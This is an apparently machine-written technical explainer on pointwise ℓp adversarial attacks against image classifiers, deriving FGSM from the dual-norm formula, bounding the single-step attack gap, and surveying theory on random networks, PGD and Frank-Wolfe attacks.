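# Pointwise ℓp adversarial attacks and the gradient of the loss

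## What a pointwise ℓp attack is

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. For example, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. The pointwise ℓp attack is an optimisation problem in which, for one input and its correct label, we look for the change up to a fixed size that most increases the model's loss (its measure of error). Researchers use the solution, or an approximation to it, to measure how robust a model is and to judge attacks that need less computation because they avoid a separate search for every input.

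### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier f takes an image x, written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

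The loss depends on both the image x and the network's weights θ, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x, called the input gradient. It has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

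### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. For any p ≥ 1, its ℓp norm is ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δᵢ|. The ℓp ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Suppose an image has only three pixels and the attacker changes them by δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this δ | Shape of the ball for three pixels |
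|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | octahedron, with corners where one pixel takes the whole change |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line length | 0.05 | sphere |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.04 | cube, with corners where every pixel changes by the full ε |

With ε = 0.05, this perturbation lies outside the ℓ1 ball, on the surface of the ℓ2 ball and inside the ℓ∞ ball.

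In three dimensions, a cube (the shape of an ℓ∞ ball) and a sphere (an ℓ2 ball) of equal volume mostly overlap. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, proved that the shared fraction of the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is below a trillionth. So a robustness result for one norm need not carry over to another. In their experiments, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 43% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 37% under an ℓ2 attack with a ball of equal volume. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks kept 52% under ℓ2 and 37% under ℓ∞. An undefended network kept 0% under either attack, so the loss of protection is real but much milder than the volumes suggest.

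### The definition

The pointwise ℓp attack at an input x with label y is

δ*(x, y) = argmax of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) defines it this way but uses δ for the radius. For images, attackers usually also require every value of the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1.

A pointwise attack treats each data point separately. The attacker solves one problem for each pair (x, y), so a test set of 10,000 images requires 10,000 separate searches. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) contrasts this with distributional attacks, where the limit applies to an average over the whole data set. A distributional attacker can therefore leave robust inputs alone and perturb fragile ones more, while a pointwise attacker has the same limit ε at every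 input.

The maximum is rarely computable for a deep network because the loss can have many local peaks inside the ball. Practical attacks instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and projects back onto the ball after each one. The loss these attacks reach is a lower bound on the maximum.

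Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise this maximum, averaged over the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as a maximisation over δ inside a minimisation over θ.

Several perturbations may attain the maximum loss. If the loss does not depend on the third pixel of the three-pixel image, then under an ℓ∞ limit every δ₃ between −ε and ε gives the same loss. This does not affect measurements of robustness, but it can matter for training. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023), by Latorre and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which a weight update based on one maximising perturbation raises the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that this happens because the best update depends on all the maximising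 perturbations together.

### Largest loss or smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues had instead picked a wrong label in advance and looked for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network output it. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network either, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the network output that label. For one small network that read handwritten digits, the perturbations they found had a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, so the direction of a perturbation matters a great deal.

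A loss-maximising attacker fixes ε and looks for the perturbation inside the ball that raises the loss most, while a minimum-norm attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The minimum-norm result gives more information in one way, because accuracy at any radius can be found by counting the inputs whose shortest successful perturbation is longer than that radius, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) plot this as a curve of accuracy against ε in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations. Adversarial training still needs the loss-maximising version, because its objective averages the maximum loss inside the ball over the training inputs.

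Two scores summarise an attack at a fixed radius. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and the fooling rate is the share whose predicted class changes. The two scores treat inputs that the model already gets wrong differently. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90 and moves 4 of the other 10 from one wrong class to another. Robust accuracy is then 30% and the fooling rate is 64%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the term "prediction change" for adversarial examples that alter the model's answer, and "corrupted instance" for those whose new answer differs from the original input's true label.

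A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, because failing to find a harmful perturbation does not show that none exists.

### Why a high loss is not the same as an error

The attack maximises neither score. In a problem with 100 classes, if the correct class has probability 0.011 and all the others lie near 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.5 and the prediction is right. If the correct class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51, the cross-entropy is only 0.71 but the prediction is wrong. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair of this kind to show that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly can still miss an adversarial example within the allowed perturbations.

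With K classes, a cross-entropy below ln 2 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A cross-entropy above ln K means that the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class has more and the prediction is wrong. In the range between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With two classes, ln 2 and ln K are equal, so there is no such range.

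Robey and colleagues also work through a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At x = (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8, cross-entropy is largest at δ = (0, 0.8). The scores there are (0.2, 0, 0), so class 1 still has the highest score and the attack fails. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57), which has the same length up to rounding, gives scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). Class 3 now has the highest score, so this attack succeeds, yet its cross-entropy is lower, 0.92 against 0.97. Robey and colleagues instead maximise the margin, which is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score, separately for each rival and keep the best result.

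That remedy resembles a targeted attack. An untargeted attack pushes the model away from the correct label and accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack pushes the model towards one chosen wrong class, and evaluators often repeat it over several targets. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared attacks on a network for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An untargeted PGD-style attack on cross-entropy left 44.06% robust accuracy. The targeted version left 38.81% but took almost six times as long to compute. An untargeted attack that replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled margin left 39.59% in about the same time as the first attack, so most of the difference came from the choice of loss rather than the targeting.

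### Two meanings of "functional attack"

Researchers use "functional" for two different ideas. One is the attack function, which Haldar and Song study. It is a single map from inputs and labels to perturbations, chosen to maximise the average loss over the data. The simplest example is a universal perturbation, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern, such as (0.05, −0.05, 0.05), to every three-pixel image.

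*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) instead defines a functional threat model, in which the attacker must apply the same function to every feature of an input, so pixels of equal value stay equal. For example, the attacker can turn the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), but not into (0.3, 0.1, 0.7). The attacker may still choose a new function for each image, so an attack can be functional in this sense and also pointwise across the data.

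### What the ball leaves out

Researchers usually justify the ball by assuming that nobody will notice a small enough change and that such a change cannot alter the correct label.

Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph is almost invisible but can produce a very large ℓp distance, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes. In a three-pixel image, moving a bright dot by one pixel turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The ℓp ball therefore excludes many changes that people would not notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, for any p from 0 to ∞, fitted human perception. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had.

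The radius alone also doesn't determine how visible a perturbation is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants looked at 40 images, each perturbed by one of four attacks at the same radius of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. The study was small, but the differences were large. Choosing ε requires a judgement about particular images and viewers. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts voted on what counted as imperceptible and settled on 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ2.

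The assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged is easier to overlook. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls a perturbation "consistent" only if it changes the model's prediction but not the correct label. The error rate under consistent attacks cannot exceed the usual robust error, and it may be lower, because the usual evaluation can count a prediction as wrong even when the perturbation has changed the correct label.

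The ℓp ball remains popular largely because it is mathematically convenient. It is convex for every p ≥ 1, and there is a simple formula for the most a linear function can increase within it.

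## Derivation: when one gradient step gives the worst perturbation

Maximising a deep network's loss over an ℓp ball is hard, but maximising a linear function over one is easy. Attackers therefore replace the loss near x with its tangent. If g is the input gradient at x, then for a small perturbation δ

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible. This linear problem has an exact solution for every p. How well the solution works on the real loss depends on how much the gradient changes inside the ball.

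### The worst perturbation for a linear function

Hölder's inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Since ‖δ‖p is at most ε, the linearised loss cannot rise by more than ε‖g‖q.

For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, and any non-zero g, exactly one perturbation achieves this rise:

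δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖q^(q−1).

We can check the formula by multiplying each δᵢ by gᵢ and summing, which gives ε Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖q. The perturbation also has ℓp norm ε, because p(q−1) = q and so Σ|δᵢ|^p = ε^p Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖q^q = ε^p. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves the formula and derives its limits at p = 1 and p = ∞.

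Every pixel moves in the direction that raises the loss, and the exponent q−1 controls how strongly the change concentrates on the pixels with the largest gradients.

At p = ∞ we have q = 1, so the exponent is 0 and the size of each gradient entry drops out. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε:

δ = ε sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the perturbation points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖2, for a rise of ε‖g‖2. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit. At p = 1 the attacker changes only the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|, by ε, and the rise is ε times that largest |gᵢ|. If several pixels tie for the largest |gᵢ|, the attacker can divide the change among them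 in any proportion.

These solutions ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limits, so clipping the FGSM image to the valid range still gives the best perturbation for a linear function. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the pixels share one budget, and clipping can leave part of it unused. If the pixel with the largest gradient entry is already at 1 and the ℓ1 step would increase it, clipping cancels the whole step, although changing another pixel would have raised the loss.

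### A worked example

A binary linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose w = (3, −4, 1), the score at x is 2, the correct class is +1 and ε = 0.3. The attacker wants to lower the score and can lower it by at most ε‖w‖q.

| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
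| ℓ∞ | 8 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| ℓ4 | 6.32 | (−0.23, 0.26, −0.16) | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | 5.10 | (−0.18, 0.24, −0.06) | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 0.3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack changes the predicted class, because at equal ε the ℓ∞ ball contains the other three. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) suggests multiplying the ℓ∞ radius by n^(1/p) to get the ℓp radius, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. With n = 3, the ℓ2 radius becomes 0.52 and the ℓ1 radius 0.9. The ℓ2 attack then lowers the score by 2.65 and the ℓ1 attack by 3.6, and both succeed.

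For this kind of model, the loss-maximising attack and the minimum-norm attack also have the same direction. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has length s/‖w‖q, which is 0.25 for ℓ∞, 0.39 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, compares the two ℓ∞ solutions, which both subtract a multiple of sign(w) from x and differ only in that multiple.

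### Why the step is exact for two-class linear models

With labels y = ±1, the cross-entropy of this classifier is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). It decreases as ys increases, so for any ε, the perturbation that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss most. The input gradient is a negative multiple of yw and is never zero, so the dual-norm formula gives the true worst perturbation.

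The choice of perturbation is exact, but the predicted size of the rise in the loss can still be badly wrong. In the worked example, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.91, but the tangent at x predicts a loss of only 0.41 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls.

The maximum loss therefore has a closed form, ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖q − ys)), and adversarial training of such a model needs no search. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point for ℓ∞ and tested the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The radius is large, but the images are nearly black and white, so people can still read the digits.

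They then applied the same formula to non-linear networks, hypothesizing that these networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". On MNIST, the standard handwritten digit dataset that the 3s and 7s came from, FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave an 89.4% error rate on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. These results show that one step is often enough to cause an error, but not how close the step comes to the largest possible loss, because nobody computed that maximum.

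Haldar and Song use linear and logistic regression to find what form the best attack function should take. In linear regression the model predicts β·x and the loss is r², where r = β·x − y is the residual. A perturbation δ changes the loss to (r + β·δ)², so the attacker increases β·δ if r is positive and decreases it if r is negative. The best ℓ∞ attack is δ = ε sign(r) sign(β). The gradient of the loss with respect to x is 2rβ, so this attack is FGSM, and it raises the loss to (|r| + ε‖β‖₁)².

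In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the gradient is (P − y)β, where P is the predicted probability of label 1. Since P lies strictly between 0 and 1, the sign of P − y depends only on the label. The best attack is ε sign(0.5 − y) sign(β), which has only two values, one for each label. An attack function that stores two fixed patterns therefore matches the pointwise attack at every input. Two patterns are also enough for linear regression, but the attacker must know the sign of the residual to choose between them.

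### Where exactness fails

In linear regression, one gradient step doesn't give the worst perturbation when the residual r is zero. The input is then at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient 2rβ is zero and doesn't indicate which directions increase the loss. Since sign(0) is 0, FGSM leaves the input unchanged, with a loss of 0. But the loss at δ is (β·δ)², which reaches its maximum of (ε‖β‖1)² at both ε sign(β) and −ε sign(β). For β = (3, −4, 1) and ε = 0.3, this maximum is 5.76.

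The residual is rarely exactly zero when the data are noisy and the model is small. But a linear model with as many coefficients as training examples can usually fit every example exactly, and then the gradient is zero at every training input. Computing the gradient at a slightly shifted input solves the problem here, because the sign step reaches one of the two best corners whenever the residual is non-zero, however small.

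With as few as three classes, one gradient step can miss the worst perturbation even where the gradient is not zero. Take a linear classifier with two inputs. The correct class always scores 0, one rival scores x₁ + x₂ and the other scores −3x₁ − 3x₂ − 2. At x = (0, 0) the scores are 0, 0 and −2, and the cross-entropy is 0.76. The first rival has the higher score of the two, so it outweighs the second in the gradient, and both entries are about 0.28. With an ℓ∞ radius of 1, FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the cross-entropy is 2.13. At the opposite corner, (−1, −1), the second rival scores 4 and the cross-entropy is 4.02. FGSM therefore leaves an attack gap of 1.89 and achieves less than half of the possible increase in cross-entropy.

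The second rival starts further behind, but its score changes three times as fast. For ε below about 0.46, the FGSM corner is still the worst one. At ε = 1, taking many small gradient steps from x would not help, because the slope towards (1, 1) stays positive all the way and the steps would end at the same wrong corner.

With two classes, the loss depends on a single difference between scores, so an attack only has to push that difference in one direction. A third class adds a second difference, and the best perturbation against one rival class may be useless against the other. Goodfellow and colleagues made a related observation about softmax regression, where usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of all the classes. Robey and colleagues' margin attack is exact for linear models, because each margin is a linear function of the input and the dual-norm formula gives its maximum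 over the ball. Comparing these maxima shows whether any perturbation in the ball changes the prediction.

### How large the gap can be for a smooth loss

For a non-linear model, the attack gap depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz on the ball with constant M, meaning that the ℓq distance between the gradients at any two points is at most M times the ℓp distance between the points. Here ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp.

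On the straight line from x to x + δ, the gradient at a fraction t of the way differs from g by at most Mt‖δ‖p. By Hölder's inequality, the slope of the loss along the line then differs from g·δ by at most Mt‖δ‖p². Integrating this bound from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that the error of the tangent approximation to the loss is at most M‖δ‖p²/2, which is at most Mε²/2 anywhere in the ball.

This error counts twice. At the true worst perturbation the loss has risen by at most ε‖g‖q + Mε²/2, since ε‖g‖q is the most the tangent can rise. At the dual-norm step the tangent rises by exactly ε‖g‖q, so the loss has risen by at least ε‖g‖q − Mε²/2. The attack gap is the difference between them at most:

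attack gap ≤ Mε².

Halving ε halves the first-order rise but quarters the bound on the gap. If Mε is a tenth of ‖g‖q, the single step achieves at least 0.95/1.05, or 90%, of the largest possible rise.

No smaller multiple of Mε² bounds the gap for all losses. An example in one dimension is the loss −Mδ|δ|/2 plus a very slight upward slope. The gradient step goes right and lowers the loss by almost Mε²/2, while a step left would raise it by almost Mε²/2, so the gap is almost Mε². In many cases, however, the bound is loose. In the three-class example, M is at most 16, so the bound at ε = 1 is 16, while the actual gap is 1.89. For the regression with zero residual, M is 2‖β‖1² = 128 and the bound is 11.52, twice the actual gap.

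M depends on the norm. If M₂ is the constant for ℓ2, the constant for ℓ∞ can be as large as nM₂, because converting each of the two norms can introduce a factor of √n. So a network with 3,072 inputs can be very smooth in ℓ2 terms and still have a useless bound for ℓ∞.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, assume that the loss is convex inside the ball, which puts its maximum on the surface. They show that the worst perturbation δ* then satisfies the dual-norm formula with the gradient taken at x + δ* instead of at x. For ℓ2, this means that δ* points along the gradient at x + δ*. One step is therefore exact if the gradients at x and at the worst point have the same direction, even if their lengths differ, as in binary logistic regression. But a perturbation can satisfy the formula without being the worst one. In the three-class example,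 (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy it, because the gradient at each corner points outwards.

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Their gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so no finite M exists. A weaker condition is enough for the ℓ2 step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers a step along the gradient of f that would change a linear function by η. It shows that the actual change in f differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length of the starting point. If the gradient changes by at most 10% in that neighbourhood, the step achieves at least 90% of the intended change, even if the gradient makes many tiny jumps.

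### One gradient step on random networks

Several theorems show that networks with random weights, as they are before training, satisfy such a condition. In these theorems, the network is fully connected and has a single output f(x) whose sign is the predicted class, the weights are mostly independent Gaussians, and the attacker measures perturbations in ℓ2.

A random linear function shows why small perturbations are enough. In n dimensions, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖2‖x‖2/√n. A step along the gradient changes the output by ‖w‖2 per unit of length, so a step of about ‖x‖2/√n changes the output's sign. With n = 3,072, that step is less than 2% of the input's length.

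Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks of fixed depth have adversarial examples at about this distance, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed that the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's width goes to zero as n grows. Under this assumption, their attack, gradient flow (the limit of infinitely many tiny steps), succeeds on any fixed non-zero input with probability tending to 1. They scale the input to length √n and show that the output is at most about √(ln n). Few neurons switch off near the input, so the gradient's length stays above a positive constant there, and a path of length about √(ln n) is long enough to change the output's sign. They do not bound how much the gradient's direction changes along the path, so the proof does not cover a single long step.

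Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to distinguish even from odd digits on MNIST images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. This distance agrees with the theorem's scale of ‖x‖2/√n, which is 1 here, although these networks were trained and their hidden layers all had the same width.

Bubeck and colleagues replaced the path with one step for networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons. Their first theorem covers smooth activation functions and widths that grow more slowly than exponentially in n. Their second covers ReLU, with k at least of order n(log n)² and at most about exp(n^0.24). In both cases the input has length √n, and one gradient step changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 1 − γ. The step is at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)) long, a bound that does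 not grow with n.

The result for smooth activations holds because the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the gradient's rate of change, which serves as M, is only about 1/√n for wide networks. With ε of order 1, the step changes the output by an amount of order 1, and the bound Mε² is only about 1/√n. So in high dimensions the step is close to the best perturbation in the whole ℓ2 ball, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem's claim that the step flips the sign.

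Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of n and k, with 100 inputs per network, and looked for the shortest step along the gradient that changed the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer and n and k both above 50, they found such a step for every input. They also did so for networks with up to six hidden layers, but these needed larger n and k.

For ReLU networks, the proof also works if the attacker replaces the gradient with the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight. This direction does not depend on the input, so an attack function for such a network needs only one fixed direction and the sign of the current output.

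Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed depth. The result requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. For any fixed non-zero input, a gradient step then reverses the output's sign without reducing its absolute value. The step's length relative to the input is at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)/n), where γ is again the allowed probability of failure. The constants grow exponentially with depth.

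The result needs some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the depth is at least n³ and the width lies in a suitable range, then with probability at least 0.9 the output is almost constant and has the same sign over all inputs of length 1, so no adversarial example exists. They left open what happens between fixed depth and depth n³.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider class of activation functions. Earlier proofs showed that the network is almost linear throughout a neighbourhood of x. Montanari and Wu show this only along the gradient, which is enough for the step to succeed. Because their argument doesn't cover other directions, it guarantees that the gradient step produces an adversarial example, but not that the step comes close to the maximum.

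Theory for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. But the proof does not show how to find them, and the distance it gives is not the best possible, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out.

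All these theorems concern untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open problem whether trained networks stay close to linear. Training can also make the gradient less useful to an attacker. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes resist those attacks but fail against many-step attacks.

### The gradient's size and the number of inputs

The dual norm also predicts how the effect of an attack grows with image size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the first-order rise in the loss is ε‖g‖1, a sum over all n inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that if a linear model's weights have average size m, FGSM changes the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to n although no pixel moves by more than ε. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and if every weight has size m, they typically change the score by εm√n. For 3,072 inputs, FGSM then changes the score about 55 times as much as noise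 of the same size per pixel.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate of the change in score from n to √n, because standard initialisation makes weights smaller when a neuron has more inputs, with m proportional to 1/√n. They proved that the √n rate also holds for deep ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. At initialisation, ‖g‖q is proportional to n^(1/q − 1/2), so the ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not depend on n and the ℓ1 norm grows like √n. If the attacker's radius scales as n^(1/p), the first-order rise in loss is proportional to √n for every p.

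The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and that the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. It also assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated. The result covers convolutional layers as long as all input pixels connect to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is true except near the image's edges. It does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

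Trained weights violate these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. After training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually removed it, but lowered accuracy somewhat. Copying pixels is artificial because it gives the attacker more values to change without adding information, but they saw essentially the same dependence when they instead shrank real images of 256 pixels per side.

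In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, vulnerability to PGD depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. But their radii were very small: 0.5% of the pixel range in this experiment and 0.08% in the one on image size. The common radius of 8/255 is 3.1%, about 6 and 39 times as large. For a smooth loss, the ratio of the bound on the attack gap to the first-order rise grows in proportion to ε, so curvature that is negligible in these experiments could matter a good deal at 8/255.

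## Theory: repeated gradient steps and the path they approximate

A single gradient step can go wrong when the gradient changes inside the ball, so PGD recomputes the gradient before each small step. As the steps shrink, PGD approaches a continuous path along which the loss never falls. But the path can end at a local maximum far below the highest loss in the ball.

### The algorithm

For an input x with label y, the attacker chooses a norm, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps, then proceeds as follows.

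1. Start from a perturbation δ inside the ball, either zero or chosen at random.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Find the direction d of norm 1 that raises the linearised loss most. The dual-norm formula gives it, with a radius of 1.
4. Move to δ + αd.
5. If this point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball. This is the projection.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
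7. Restart from other random perturbations and keep the result with the highest loss.

| Norm | Direction d | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | sign(g) | clip every entry to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | g/‖g‖2 | if the length exceeds ε, shrink δ to length ε |
| ℓ1 | the sign of gᵢ at the pixel with the largest \|gᵢ\|, zero elsewhere | lower all the \|δᵢ\| by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε |

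Clipping pixel values to the valid range only moves them back towards their original values, so the perturbation stays in the ball.

A two-pixel example shows what the extra gradients are worth. Take the loss

L(δ) = δ₁(1 − 2δ₂²) + 2.5δ₂² + 0.01δ₂,

an ℓ∞ radius of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The gradient is (1 − 2δ₂², 0.01 + (5 − 4δ₁)δ₂).

| Step | δ | Loss | Signs of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
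| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | +, + |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.51 | −, + |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 2.01 | −, + |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 2.51 | −, + |
| 5 | (−0.5, 1) | 3.01 | −, + |
| 6 | (−1, 1) | 3.51 | −, + |

FGSM moves to (1, 1) in one step and stops there, with a loss of 1.51. PGD passes through the same corner, but the gradient's sign for the first pixel is reversed there, so PGD moves that pixel back the other way and ends at the true maximum, 3.51.

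The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel needs four steps to move from its original value to its limit and eight to move from one limit to the other, so a run of five steps cannot reach every point in the ball from every start. Larger steps cover the ball faster, but a signed step has the same size however small the gradient is, so near a peak inside the ball, PGD with a constant α jumps back and forth across the peak instead of settling on it.

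A random start helps when the gradient at the original input is zero, as in a regression with zero residual, or misleading. Restarts give the attacker several chances to start near a higher local maximum of the loss.

PGD developed from FGSM. Haldar and Song credit the iterative version to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who in 2016 repeated the signed step with a smaller step size and clipped the result. A year later, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, applied to the negative of the loss, which is why an attack that increases the loss has "descent" in its name. They also started it from random points in the ball, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

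### Steps that need no projection

The Frank-Wolfe method replaces the projection with an average. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, survey the method and list ℓp attacks among its uses. At each step the attacker computes the perturbation s that would be best in the whole ball if the loss were linear with the current gradient, and then moves part of the way towards it:

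δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1.

The new point also lies in the ball, because the ball is convex and contains both δ and s. If δ starts at zero and γ = 1, the first ℓ∞ step is FGSM.

Finding s takes time proportional to the number of pixels, and Bomze and colleagues note that solving this kind of linear problem often takes less computation than a projection. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 the saving is slight, because clipping and rescaling are also fast. The method is more distinctive for ℓ1, where s changes a single pixel, so after k steps from zero the attacker has changed at most k pixels.

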